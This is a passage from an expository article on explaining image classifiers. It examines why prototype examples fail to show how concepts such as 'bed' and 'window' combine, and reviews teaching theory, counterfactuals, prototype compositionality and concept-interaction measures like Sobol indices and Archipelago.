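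The number of prototypes needed also depends on the design of the network. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L₂*, extended the test to other prototype networks and trained new ones on three of the datasets. For the bird photographs, ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes on average (83.9% accuracy), ProtoPool 67 (82.5%) and PIP-Net 18 (82.7%). PIP-Net has few non-zero weights and no negative ones, so most prototypes have no effect on the predicted class and its score is easy to determine. A person could look through 18 prototypes, but the standard deviation of 38 means that some photographs need many more.

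A guarantee of this kind is conditional, so it does not show that a concept is enough by itself. In the made-up photograph, "bed and window" guarantees "bedroom" only if nothing else matches better than the window does. If the photograph also contained exact matches for the sink and the stove, "kitchen" would have the highest score, 9.21, even with the bed and the window still in view.

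## Why a set of examples leaves open how concepts combine

ProtoPNet's weighted sum lets a viewer calculate how the score changes when an object is missing. A set of selected photographs comes with no such formula. The viewer knows only which objects each photograph contains and whether the classifier accepted it, and many rules fit that information.

### Counting the rules that still fit

Suppose an explanation of the bedroom classifier consists of six prototypes. Each one shows a bed and a window, and the classifier accepts all six. Suppose also that its answer depends only on these two objects. A photograph can contain both, only the bed, only the window, or neither. A rule gives a "yes" or a "no" for each of these four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The prototypes fix the answer for "both" and leave the other three open, so 2³ = 8 rules still fit:

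| Rule | Bed only | Window only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| bed AND window | no | no | no |
| bed | yes | no | no |
| window | no | yes | no |
| bed OR window | yes | yes | no |
| both or neither | no | no | yes |
| bed OR NOT window | yes | no | yes |
| window OR NOT bed | no | yes | yes |
| always yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each column has four yeses and four noes, so testing a photograph of any missing combination eliminates half of the rules, whether the classifier accepts or rejects it. For example, if it accepts a photograph with only a bed, that eliminates "bed AND window", "window", "both or neither" and "window OR NOT bed". Testing photographs of all three missing combinations leaves only one of the eight rules. Adding more prototypes with both objects eliminates none of the rules, however many are added.

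It may be reasonable to assume that a bed or a window never counts against a bedroom. Vasu and colleagues, for instance, state their explanations as formulas without negation. If we assume this and ignore the rule that accepts everything, the first four rows of the table remain. They still differ on whether the classifier requires both objects, accepts either, or ignores one. A photograph of an empty room doesn't help, because all four rules reject it. To tell the rules apart, the viewer needs to see a bed without a window and a window without a bed.

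The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of concepts. Ten concepts form 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which allow 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, a number with 309 digits. Six prototypes that show six different combinations still leave 2¹⁰¹⁸ rules possible. Testing each pair separately would take two photographs per pair, or 90 in all, and leave more than 900 combinations unseen. How two concepts combine can also depend on what else is in the room. In the made-up ProtoPNet, either a bed or a window was enough in a room without a sink, but a room with a sink needed both.

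Methods that extract rules from data have the same gap. In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) train networks that take concepts as inputs. For each item in a dataset, they record which of the relevant concepts are present and the network's output. They then use OR to join the combinations that gave a positive output. In one of their examples, "(person AND nose) OR (NOT person AND nose)" simplifies to "nose". This simplification is possible only because the data include noses both with and without a person.

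Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations may be missing from the record. A formula built in this way is false for every missing combination, regardless of what the network would output. If all the accepted rooms in the data had both a bed and a window, and all the rejected rooms had neither, the formula would be "bed AND window" even if the network would also accept a room with only one of them. A researcher could enter the missing combinations directly because these networks take concepts as inputs, but testing a network that takes photographs would require a photograph of each combination.

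Formulas for single units also have this problem. The two formulas about flowers, ball pits and dining rooms in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* are an example.

### What whole photographs and patches leave out

A whole photograph shows that the bed and the window occurred together, but not which of them mattered. Patches are meant to show which part mattered by isolating each one, but they don't record which parts occurred together. Suppose one collection has 100 photographs, each with a bed and a window, and another has 100 photographs with only a bed and 100 with only a window. Both collections can yield the same two groups of patches, 100 headboards and 100 windows. With the classifier's answers, the second collection would show whether either object alone is enough, but the first would not.

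Marking the patches on the original photographs restores the information about which objects appeared together. The viewer then knows that both objects were present and that the method rates both as important, but not whether the network needs both (AND) or at least one of them (OR). Top-activating photographs that all show a bed under a window leave the same question open.

### Why typical photographs are the least informative

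Suppose a collection contains 1,000 photographs of bedrooms. 900 show a bed and a window, 80 only a bed, 15 only a window, and 5 neither. A classifier that requires both objects accepts 900 photographs, and one that requires at least one of them accepts 995. A viewer could tell the two classifiers apart only from the 95 photographs on which they disagree.

Six photographs drawn at random from the collection would all show both a bed and a window 53% of the time. We would have to draw 199 to have a 95% chance of including at least one room with a window but no bed. Selecting typical photographs can make such rooms even less likely to appear, because it favours the dense part of the collection, where beds and windows occur together. Both classifiers could easily have the same six photographs as prototypes.

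If prototypes are drawn only from accepted photographs, they also can't show whether the classifier requires both a bed and a window. If it does, every accepted photograph shows both. But the same would be true if the classifier required only a bed and the collection happened to contain no bed without a window. To tell these cases apart, the viewer has to see rejected photographs, or learn that the collection contained no photographs of a bed without a window.

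### How many well-chosen examples are enough

Teaching theory, a branch of machine-learning theory, studies how many examples a helpful teacher needs. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, a report whose journal version appeared in 1995, start from a class C of possible rules. A teaching sequence for a rule c is a list of labelled examples that c fits and no other rule in C does. The teaching dimension of C is the length of the shortest such sequence for whichever rule needs the most examples:

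TD(C) = max over rules c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c).

Because the sequence leaves only one rule, it works for any learner who chooses a rule that fits the examples. For ANDs of r concepts out of n, without negation, Goldman and Kearns prove that the number of examples required is

min(r + 1, n).

Suppose the classifier's rule is "bed AND wall AND window" and the viewer knows that it is an AND of some of ten listed objects. Then r = 3 and n = 10, so four photographs are enough:

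| Listed objects in the photograph | Answer | AND rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| (before any photograph) | – | 1,024 |
| Bed, wall, window | yes | 8 |
| Wall, window | no | 4 |
| Bed, window | no | 2 |
| Bed, wall | no | 1 |

The accepted photograph contains none of the other seven objects, so the classifier doesn't require any of them. Each rejected photograph lacks exactly one of the remaining three, which shows that the classifier requires that object. If the rule required all ten objects, the accepted photograph would be unnecessary, which is why the formula has n as an upper limit.

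Two rejected photographs could not replace the three. Each lacks at least one required object. A rule that requires only one of these missing objects per photograph, and so at most two objects in total, would also reject both photographs and accept everything the true rule accepts. The viewer would therefore have at least two rules left. A single photograph that lacks two of the objects doesn't help either. If a room with only a window is rejected, the reason could be the missing bed or the missing wall.

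A photograph of a typical bedroom is much less useful for narrowing down the rules. If it contains all ten objects, it fits all 1,024 AND rules, and a thousand such photographs would not rule any out. The accepted photograph in the table shows an unusual, almost bare room, and the other three are not in the class at all.

An OR reverses the roles of acceptance and rejection. To teach "bed OR window", the teacher shows a rejected room with the other eight objects but neither of these two. The teacher then shows the same room with only a bed added, and then with only a window added. Most of these examples are accepted, but each accepted room contains only one of the two objects. Representative positive examples are therefore the wrong selection for questions about how concepts combine, but a different selection can answer them.

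These small numbers depend on how much the viewer knows about the form of the rule. If an AND may also contain negations, Goldman and Kearns show that the viewer needs min(r + 2, n + 1) examples. The extra example is a second accepted photograph that reverses the presence or absence of every irrelevant object in the first. For an OR of k ANDs without negation, with ℓ concept mentions in total, they show that ℓ + k examples are enough. "(Bed AND window) OR cot" has ℓ = 3 and k = 2, so five examples are enough.

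However, the viewer has to know k. Otherwise, they can't rule out that the classifier also accepts "hammock AND window", because none of the five photographs shows a hammock. Servedio (2001) proves in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that even for negation-free formulas of moderate size, the required number of examples can grow exponentially with the number of concepts. If any rule is possible, the teacher has to show all 1,024 combinations of ten concepts, because an unseen combination could have either answer.

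A viewer needs fewer examples if they assume that the teacher is being helpful. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) show in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* that two examples are then enough for any AND, even with negations. In their illustration, a rule accepts the strings 0100 and 0111, where 1 means that a concept is present and 0 that it is absent. The examples fit "NOT first AND second", but also "NOT first", "second" and the rule that accepts everything. Zilles and colleagues expect most people to choose "NOT first AND second", because a helpful teacher would have varied the first two positions if they didn't matter.

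This reasoning can mislead someone who looks at prototypes. A method like MMD-critic selects photographs to match the distribution of the data, so all six may show a bed and a window only because most bedrooms have both. A viewer who assumes a teacher chose them will conclude that the classifier needs both objects.

### Criticisms, near misses and counterfactuals

Besides prototypes, an explanation can include other examples such as criticisms, and one of these could be a room without a window. But a criticism tends to differ from the prototypes in several ways. If the classifier rejects a ship's cabin that has no window, the reason could be the missing window, the bunk or the wood panelling.

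A near miss, an example that just fails to belong to the class, is better suited to the task. In lecture slides on explanation and teaching, Schmid (2024) connects near misses with Patrick Winston's 1970 work on learning structural descriptions from examples. The rejected photographs in Goldman and Kearns's construction are near misses in a strict sense, because each lacks exactly one required object.

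Counterfactuals and semi-factuals also provide contrasts. If the classifier rejects a room that matches a prototype except for a missing window, that room is a counterfactual and shows that the window was needed there. If the classifier accepts it, the room can serve as a semi-factual, and the window was not needed. Both answers are informative, but one counterfactual may not be enough. The following table starts from a photograph with both objects and lists the smallest changes that lead to rejection:

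| Rule | Smallest changes that lead to rejection |
|---|---|
| bed AND window | remove the bed; remove the window |
| bed | remove the bed |
| window | remove the window |
| bed OR window | remove both |

The complete list of smallest changes identifies the rule, but if a method returns only "remove the bed", the rule could be either "bed" or "bed AND window". A viewer who removes one object at a time and sees no effect might also conclude that neither object matters, when either is enough on its own.

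The main practical problem is finding such examples in real data. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) illustrates what makes a counterfactual good with an app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit. An 80 kg man who drinks six units on an empty stomach is over the limit after one hour. In a good counterfactual, the same man is under the limit after an hour and a half. In a bad one, the person under the limit is a woman who has eaten a full meal, drunk 6.5 units and waited three hours. Four things have changed, so the reader can't tell which made the difference.

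Keane and Smyth count a counterfactual as good if it differs in at most two features. They compared pairs of cases from different classes in 20 widely used tabular datasets. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1% of the pairs were good by this standard, and most pairs differed in more than five features. This is partly because they required exact matches, which are rare for measurements such as weight. But they report that the proportion typically remained very low even when they treated values within 1% of each other as equal.

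They infer that few cases have a good counterfactual, but the percentages for pairs don't establish this. In the alcohol data, 1.5% of the 19 million pairs, or about 285,000, differed in two features, so the share of cases with at least one good counterfactual could be much higher than 1.5%.

With photographs, it may be easier to find two that match on ten yes-or-no concepts, but they will still differ in furniture, light and camera angle. The dataset would also have to include photographs where one concept appears without the other. Poché and colleagues point out that generated counterfactuals can be closer to the original than natural ones. They also cite a warning that the line between a counterfactual and a semi-factual may cross the classifier's decision boundary several times, so even a pair of them can make the boundary look simpler than it is.

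Keane and Smyth's remedy combines natural and generated examples. When the data contain a good pair of examples, their method uses the difference between the two as a pattern for changing other cases, and the model then labels the results. For the bedroom classifier, if two photographs matched except for a window, the method would remove the window from other photographs.

*GIFT*, a method for image classifiers published in 2026, generates many counterfactual images and uses a vision–language model to describe the changes in words. A large language model then combines these descriptions into hypotheses about the classifier's general rules. Finally, the method tests the hypotheses by altering images and measuring the effect. This test is essential because several rules can fit the same set of single changes. Masking objects in existing photographs can also produce combinations missing from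 the examples.

### What the viewer has to know

Even an ideal set of contrasts works only if the viewer knows which concepts to consider. In the four-photograph example, the accepted photograph rules out the other seven objects because the viewer has a list of ten. Without a list, the viewer might think that the classifier also needs the floor, the soft light or the camera height, which may be the same in all four photographs. The construction requires a photograph that leaves out every irrelevant property, and no photograph can do that.

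Varied positive examples can partly make up for this. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) points out that we teach a child the word "dog" by showing different types of dogs, so that the child doesn't take the word to mean only dalmatians. Similarly, accepted bedrooms with different floors, lighting and camera angles would show that no particular floor, lighting or angle is necessary. But the photographs have to vary in the property in question, and the person choosing them may not have thought of that property either.

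The best examples also depend on who is learning from them. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* describes a neural network (the teacher) that chooses examples to train another network (the student). The chosen examples can work well for the student and still make no sense to people. The researchers therefore trained the student on random examples first, then kept it fixed while they trained the teacher to choose examples for it. The teacher then chose examples that people could interpret, including examples of Boolean concepts, which are yes-or-no rules of the kind considered here.

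*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) makes the assumptions about the viewer explicit. Its method models how the viewer draws conclusions from examples, and scores a set of examples by how closely the modelled viewer's beliefs come to match the AI system being explained. This criterion is much closer than typicality to what questions about combinations require. However, the quality of the selection depends on how accurate the model of the viewer is, and a set chosen for someone thinking about windows may not help someone thinking about light.

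Sometimes the examples show that the list of concepts is incomplete. If the classifier accepts one room with a bed and no window but rejects another such room, none of the 16 rules fits, so something besides beds and windows must affect the answer. A set of prototypes that all receive the same answer can't produce such a contradiction.

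## Whether a prototype for a combination can be built from prototypes of its parts

A viewer may have good prototypes for "bed" and "window" but no photograph chosen to represent the two together. Deriving a prototype for the combination from the other two would save a lot of work. Psychologists and philosophers have long argued over whether people do this with their own concepts. In that debate, a prototype is a person's stored description of what members of a category are usually like. An item's typicality is how good an example of the category people judge it to be, so a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

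### Pet fish and striped apples

The dispute goes back to *On the adequacy of prototype theory as a theory of concepts* (Osherson and Smith, 1981). At the time, most supporters of prototype theory relied on fuzzy set theory, in which an item belongs to a set to some degree between 0 and 1. Its usual rule for "A and B" takes the lower of the item's degrees of membership in A and in B. A guppy is a poor example of a pet and of a fish but an excellent example of a pet fish, so the rule rates it too low as a pet fish.

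A striped apple causes the same problem. If its typicality is 0.8 as a striped thing and 0.3 as an apple (made-up numbers), the rule gives it 0.3 as a striped apple. Most people would rate it far higher, perhaps at 0.9.

A year later, Smith and Osherson tested these intuitions with 48 pictured objects in *Conceptual Combination and Fuzzy Set Theory*. One group of 20 people rated how well each object fitted an adjective, another rated how well it fitted a noun, and a third rated how well it fitted the combination. The table gives the mean ratings on a ten-point scale for objects that fitted the adjective, with the lower rating and the average added for comparison.

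| Type of combination | Adjective | Noun | Combination | Lower of the two | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective tells us little about the noun ("unsliced apple") | 8.71 | 7.25 | 8.65 | 7.25 | 7.98 |
| Adjective is usual for the noun ("red apple") | 8.50 | 7.81 | 8.87 | 7.81 | 8.16 |
| Adjective is unusual for the noun ("brown apple") | 6.93 | 3.54 | 8.52 | 3.54 | 5.24 |

The rule fails in every row, including the first, where Smith and Osherson expected it to work. Multiplying the two degrees would give even lower values. Taking the higher rating works for the first two rows but not the third, and fuzzy set theory already uses the higher value for "or".

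Another of their demonstrations, recounted by Hampton and Jönsson (2012) in *Typicality and Compositionality*, rules out every formula that uses only the typicalities of the parts. A shape halfway between a circle and a square is as good a circle as it is a square, and it has only one degree of roundness. Any such formula must therefore give the same result for "round circle" and "round square", even though the shape is a much better example of a round square than of a round circle.

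Fodor and Lepore (1996), in *The red herring and the pet fish*, draw the stronger conclusion that concepts can't be prototypes. They argue that people can understand an unlimited number of new phrases only if concepts are compositional, meaning that the content of a complex concept depends only on its parts and how they are put together. Prototypes, they argue, are not compositional. They add that many logical combinations have no prototype. "Not a cat" has a clear meaning, but nothing is a typical non-cat, and the same seems true of "NOT window".

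### Three replies

The first reply combines the contents of the prototypes instead of the typicality ratings. *Combining Prototypes* (Smith, Osherson and colleagues, 1988) represents a prototype as a list of attributes such as colour and shape. Each attribute has a weight that reflects how well it distinguishes the category from others, and a number of votes spread over its possible values. To score an item on an attribute, the model takes the number of votes the item shares with the prototype, subtracts the votes that only one of them has, and multiplies the result by the weight. An adjective moves all the votes for its attribute to the value it names and raises that attribute's weight.

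In their illustration, "apple" has 25 colour votes for red and 5 for green, with a weight of 1. A particular brown apple has 30 votes for brown and shares none of these, so colour contributes 0 − 30 − 30 = −60. Shape and texture add 6.25, for a total of about −54. "Brown apple" has all 30 colour votes on brown and a weight of 2, so colour contributes 2 × 30 = 60 and the total is about 66. A red apple scores about 21 as an apple and 66 as a red apple. The score rises by 120 for the brown apple and 45 for the red one, which reproduces the finding that the effect is largest for unusual adjectives.

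Smith and colleagues then built prototypes of fruit and vegetables from properties that people had listed, and used them to predict ratings by another 30 people. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged 0.88 for red, white, round and long vegetables, although the model had four parameters fitted to these ratings. The model's predictions were poor for white fruit and long fruit, probably because hardly any of the fruits on the list were white or long.

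The weak point is the assumption that an adjective changes only its own attribute. Smith and colleagues cite a finding by Medin and Shoben that people consider small spoons more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones. "Wooden" seems to change the expected size as well, or people may simply remember the wooden spoons they have seen.

In Hampton's composite prototype model, people merge the features of both concepts, and a feature's importance in the combination is roughly a weighted average of its importance in each part. They drop features that conflict, such as "cuddly" for a pet fish. They also add features from experience that neither part had. Pet birds, for example, live in cages, though most pets and most birds don't. A guppy can therefore match the merged "pet fish" prototype better than it matches the prototype for "pet" or "fish".

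However, similarity to a merged prototype differs from a logical AND. Suppose membership in A requires any two of three features, membership in B requires any two of three others, and the merged concept requires any four of the six. An item with three A features and one B feature then belongs to "A and B" but not to B. Hampton and Jönsson report that people classify this way, accepting some items as "sports that are also games" while rejecting the same items from one of the two categories. They concede that most prototype combinations are not strictly compositional, because general knowledge also contributes, but they deny that this stops people from understanding new phrases.

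Del Pinal (2016), in *Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts*, considers that concession too large. He says strict compositionality requires that every feature of the combination come from one of its parts and that the same procedure apply to all phrases of the same form. The strongest evidence against his view comes from a study by Johnson and Keil, in which people said that an "arctic bicycle" has spiked tyres, a feature they had not listed for either "arctic" or "bicycle".

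His answer is that people store far more with a word than they use on any one occasion, including what a thing is for and where it comes from. Context selects some of this information before the words combine, and nothing else is added as they combine. There is good evidence for the selection step: people process "cow" more easily than "horse" after reading about someone milking an animal on a farm, and "horse" more easily than "cow" after reading about someone riding one. On this account, the idea of spiked tyres must either already be stored with one of the words or be inferred after the words have combined.

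The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to separate knowledge of a word from general knowledge of the world. If enough information is stored with "arctic", almost any new feature could count as inherited, and it is hard to see what observation would count against Del Pinal's view. It seems settled that typicality in the parts does not determine typicality in the combination.

### Adding concept vectors

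The ratings above come from people, so they are not evidence about how a network represents anything. In a network, we can try the combination directly, because its concepts are vectors and vectors can be added. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, call a representation R compositional if, for some positive weights,

R(red and sphere) = w₁R(red) + w₂R(sphere).

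They measure how strongly an image expresses a concept by the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the concept's vector. If the equation holds, an image's score for "red and sphere" is also a weighted sum of its scores for "red" and "sphere".

A vector that works well for one concept may still be useless for building a prototype of a combination. Suppose that red spheres lie at (1, 1) in latent space, red cubes at (1, −1), blue spheres at (−1, 1) and blue cubes at (−1, −1). The average of all red images is (1, 0), the average of all spheres is (0, 1), and their sum is (1, 1), where the red spheres lie. Suppose instead that an extraction method returns (1, −0.9) for "red" and (0.9, 1) for "sphere". The table shows each image's dot product with these vectors.

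| Image | "Red" | "Sphere" | Sum of the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red sphere | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Red cube | 1.9 | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| Blue sphere | −1.9 | 0.1 | −1.8 |
| Blue cube | −0.1 | −1.9 | −2.0 |

Each vector separates its concept perfectly, since all red images score above zero for "red" and all blue images score below it. But the sum of the vectors barely distinguishes red spheres from red cubes.

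Stein and colleagues tested real vectors from three datasets: computer-generated objects in three colours and three shapes, photographs of birds in three colours and three sizes, and true or false statements on three topics. The image vectors came from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and the statement vectors came from the language model Llama 2. The reference vector for each concept was the average of the vectors of all items labelled with it. For each combination, they then trained a linear model to recognise it from the scores for its two parts. They measured success by mean average precision, which is 1 if every item with the combination ranks above every item without it.

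In another test, each item's vector was rebuilt as a weighted sum of the vectors of its concepts. The last column of the table gives the error for the objects (lower is better).

| Source of the concept vectors | Objects | Birds | Statements | Rebuilding error, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of labelled items | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 | 3.162 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 | 3.684 |
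| k-means, as in ACE | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 | 3.474 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 | 3.367 |
| A form of NMF | 0.780 | 0.629 | 0.525 | 3.716 |
| Concept Transformer | 0.575 | 0.510 | 0.428 | 4.929 |
| Random vectors | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 | 4.925 |
| CCE, their own method | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 | 3.163 |

For the coloured objects, CLIP's labelled averages combine perfectly, so other methods do poorly there because of how they extract concepts, not because of the network. The clearest case is NMF, whose vectors distinguished the individual colours and shapes well, with an average score of 0.907 out of 1 on a standard measure of separation, but predicted the combinations much less well. Concept Transformer, a method that learns concepts while training a classifier, was close to random on the objects and the statements.

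PCA is harder to judge because it ranked the combinations of colour and shape almost perfectly but rebuilt the vectors poorly. On the statements, it did no better than random vectors, but even the labelled averages reached only 0.625, so extraction isn't the only difficulty there.

The labelled averages for concepts of different kinds, such as a colour and a shape, were also roughly at right angles, while those for two colours were not. Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE) uses this pattern to find concepts. It searches for a subspace in which the data form tight clusters, takes the cluster centres as the concepts of one kind, removes that subspace from the data and repeats the search.

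Requiring the vectors to be at right angles would not be enough, because the two faulty vectors in the example are also at right angles. Searching for clusters helps because the four kinds of image form two tight groups along (1, 0), at 1 and −1, but spread out over four values along (1, −0.9).

CCE had the lowest reconstruction error of the extraction methods on all three datasets, but in the ranking test it was ahead only on the object dataset. On the bird dataset, its ranking score was within 0.02 of those of PCA, k-means, dictionary learning and NMF.

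The ranking test is also easier than deriving a combination from its parts, because the linear model learns its weights from labelled examples of that combination. With the faulty vectors above, 1 part "red" and 19 parts "sphere" would point exactly at the red spheres, but red cubes would need 19 parts "red" and 1 part "cube". A viewer who had never seen the combinations couldn't guess these weights. Stein and colleagues also added vectors directly, and "white birds" plus "birds in hands", for instance, gave white birds in hands. These were selected examples, so they show that simple addition can work but not how often it does.

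Some combinations can't be expected to equal the sum of their parts. Stein and colleagues give "hot dog" as an example, and note that their approach doesn't distinguish a small car that is blue from a car that is a small kind of blue car. A concept that forms a curved surface in latent space has no single vector to add.

Even if addition worked perfectly, it would not show whether the bedroom classifier requires both a bed and a window or accepts either. CRAFT's concept amounts have the same limitation.

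### Learning the combination directly

The alternative is to look for combinations in the network's own decisions. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, do this with Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX). The method finds prototypes for a class of a trained network as follows:

1. Run the training images of the class through the network.
2. For each image, compute how much each concept contributed to the class score. These contributions, called relevances, form a vector ν. In the experiments, every neuron in a layer counts as a concept.
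3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the vectors, which describes them as a few overlapping clusters, each with a centre μ and a covariance matrix that records how the relevances vary together.
4. Treat each centre as a prototype, and show the training image closest to it.

A prototype here is therefore a typical combination of reasons for a decision. For a new image, the difference ν − μ shows which concepts contributed more or less than in the prototype. In one photograph that the network classified as a flamingo, "water" contributed more and "red colour" less.

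Relevances suit this purpose better than activations, because a concept can be strongly active without affecting the class score. Dreyer and colleagues computed one prototype for each of eight related animal classes and matched new images to the nearest prototype. Depending on the network, 56% to 71% of the matches were correct with relevances, compared with 28% to 40% with each neuron's highest activation.

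The prototypes also revealed combinations that people would be unlikely to think of testing. In ImageNet's "carton" class, the most characteristic concept was a Chinese watermark over the images. In another group of images, which showed cats sitting in cartons, the network used cat features as evidence for "carton". This group got its own prototype only when the researchers asked for more prototypes. The user chooses the number of clusters, and the covariance estimates become unstable when a class has few images.

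A prototype of this kind shows which concepts are relevant together, but not whether each is necessary. Suppose two versions of the bedroom classifier both output 0.1 for an empty room and 0.7 for a room with a bed and a window. One outputs 0.7 only if both objects are present, and the other outputs 0.7 if at least one is. If the relevance method divides the increase of 0.6 evenly between the two objects, both versions get the same prototype, (0.3, 0.3).

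The same centre can arise from rooms that never contain both objects. In the second version, a room with only a bed has the vector (0.6, 0), and a room with only a window has (0, 0.6). With equal numbers of each and a single cluster, the centre is again (0.3, 0.3). The covariance of −0.09 would show that one relevance tends to be high when the other is low, but a viewer who sees only the centre would mistake the bed and the window for a pair. If the training set contains rooms with only one of the objects, two clusters would give correct prototypes, and the scores of the rooms in each cluster would show that either object can be enough.

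Dreyer and colleagues tested their prototypes by setting a prototype's most relevant concepts to zero in the network, one after another, and measuring how far the class score fell. As in ACE's removal tests, earlier concepts stay removed when the next one is removed, so the effect of removing only the second concept remains unknown.

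## Testing whether two concepts interact

To find out how two concepts combine, we need four scores. For a photograph of a bed under a window, a researcher runs the classifier on the photograph as it is, with the window hidden, with the bed hidden, and with both hidden. The usual way to hide an object is to mask it, which means replacing its pixels with black, grey or a blur. The interaction is

f(bed and window) − f(bed) − f(window) + f(neither).

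This is the difference the bed makes when the window is visible, minus the difference it makes when the window is hidden.

### Why the scale matters

Many classifiers compute a logit, a number z that can be positive or negative, and then convert it to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the four logits are 0, −2, −2 and −4.

| Output scale | Both | Bed only | Window only | Neither | Interaction |
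|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| Decision (1 if the probability is at least 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three results are correct. Each object adds 2 to the logit whether or not the other is visible, so the network adds up the evidence. But it classifies the photograph as a bedroom only if both objects are visible. If a lamp raised all four logits by 4, the interaction would still be 0 on the logit scale but −0.28 on the probability scale. Logits are better for studying how the network combines evidence, while decisions are better for finding out whether it needs both objects.

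On the decision scale, the interaction is 1 if the classifier needs both objects, −1 if either is enough, and 0 if only one of them matters. It is also 0 if the classifier accepts all four versions, so a researcher should report the four scores as well as the interaction.

Testing one photograph shows only whether the concepts interact in that photograph. A global test requires many photographs, and averaging the results can mislead because opposite interactions cancel out. In the made-up ProtoPNet, the interaction between bed and window was −0.28 on the probability scale without a sink and +0.25 with one. The average over equal numbers of rooms with and without a sink would be close to zero, although the interaction is strong in every room.

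### What one number per concept hides

Most importance measures give each concept a single number. Suppose beds and windows each appear in half of the photographs, independently. One classifier outputs the product of the two concepts, which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Another outputs their average, which is 0.5 if only one is present. Each classifier treats the two concepts alike, so any reasonable measure ranks them equally in both cases.

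Sobol indices divide up the variance of the output, and we can compute two of them per concept to test whether it interacts with others. The first-order index is the share of the variance that the concept accounts for alone, and the total index adds every share that it accounts for jointly with other concepts.

The product has the outputs 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a variance of 3/16. Its mean is 1/2 with a bed and 0 without one, and the variance of these two means is 1/16. The first-order index is therefore 1/3 for the bed, and likewise for the window. The remaining 1/3 is the interaction, which raises both total indices to 2/3. For the average, the variance is 1/8 and the variance of the two means is again 1/16. Each concept has a first-order index of 1/2, so there is no interaction.

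| Rule | First-order index of each concept | Total index of each concept | Four-score interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product (bed AND window) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Bed OR window | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1 |
| Exactly one of the two | 0 | 1 | −2 |

A gap between the two indices shows an interaction but not its sign, so AND and OR get identical values. CRAFT ranks concepts by the total index alone, which doesn't separate a concept's own effect from its joint effects.

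### More than two concepts

With more than two concepts, the result for a pair depends on which others are visible. The Shapley–Taylor interaction index therefore averages the pair's result over all possible orders of the concepts. For each order, it tests the pair with only those other concepts visible that come before both members.

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a photograph contains a bed, a window and a wall, and 0 otherwise. The interaction between bed and window is 1 if the wall is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The wall comes first in a third of the orders in which the three objects can be revealed, so the pair's index is 1/3, and the same holds for the other two pairs. But a classifier that adds 1/3 for every pair present also has an index of 1/3 for each pair, so the index for pairs doesn't show whether a classifier responds to the three objects together or to each pair separately.

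Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, use a measure that can, the Harsanyi dividend. For a set T of concepts it is

d(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S), summed over all subsets S of T,

where v(S) is the output with only the concepts in S visible. For a pair, this is the four-score interaction with everything else hidden. For all three objects, it is 1 for the first classifier and 1 − 3 × 1/3 = 0 for the second. The difficulty is that the number of subsets doubles with each added concept, and 20 concepts already have about a million. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, put the limit of earlier interaction methods at about 20 features.

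### Archipelago

In an image divided into 49 regions, a thorough test of a single pair would have to consider 2⁴⁷ settings of the other regions, or about 141 trillion. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, introduced Archipelago, which uses only two of these settings:

1. Compute the interaction of each pair with all other regions visible, and again with all of them hidden.
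2. Square the two results and average them.
3. Keep the pairs with the highest values.
4. Merge pairs that overlap. If bed and window interact, and so do window and wall, the method returns bed, window and wall as one set.

This still tests every pair but avoids testing larger sets. For 49 regions, about 2,450 runs are enough because the pairs share many masked images. The merging relies on every pair interacting whenever three or more features interact. The reverse doesn't hold, so a merged set may consist of two separate pairwise interactions. Squaring also removes the sign, which is needed to tell whether the network requires both objects or accepts either.

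Archipelago can miss an interaction that requires some of the other objects to be visible and others hidden. Suppose a bed and a window interact only in a room that has a wall but no sink. If the photograph contains both a wall and a sink, the sink prevents the interaction when all the other objects are visible, and the missing wall prevents it when they are all hidden. Tsang and colleagues assume that such cases are unlikely. They checked this on a text classifier and on 100 images by adding further random settings. The list of strongest pairs became fairly stable soon after the first of these was added.

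On three artificial functions with known interactions, Archipelago ranked the pairs perfectly, while four rival methods did little better than chance and a fifth did not apply. However, the researchers had built these functions around the settings that Archipelago tests. On a function made of ordinary products, four of the five rivals also ranked the pairs perfectly.

The strength of an interaction also differs from the total effect of the set. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower the score of a film review by 2, but together lower it by only 3. Their interaction is −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = +1, although both words make the review more negative. Archipelago therefore reports a second number, the score with only the set visible minus the score with everything hidden, which here is −3. This number agreed with human labels of image segments better than rival measures did, scoring 0.919 compared with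 0.786 for the runner-up, though such agreement is more evidence that an explanation is plausible to people than that it is faithful to the model.

### Hundreds of features

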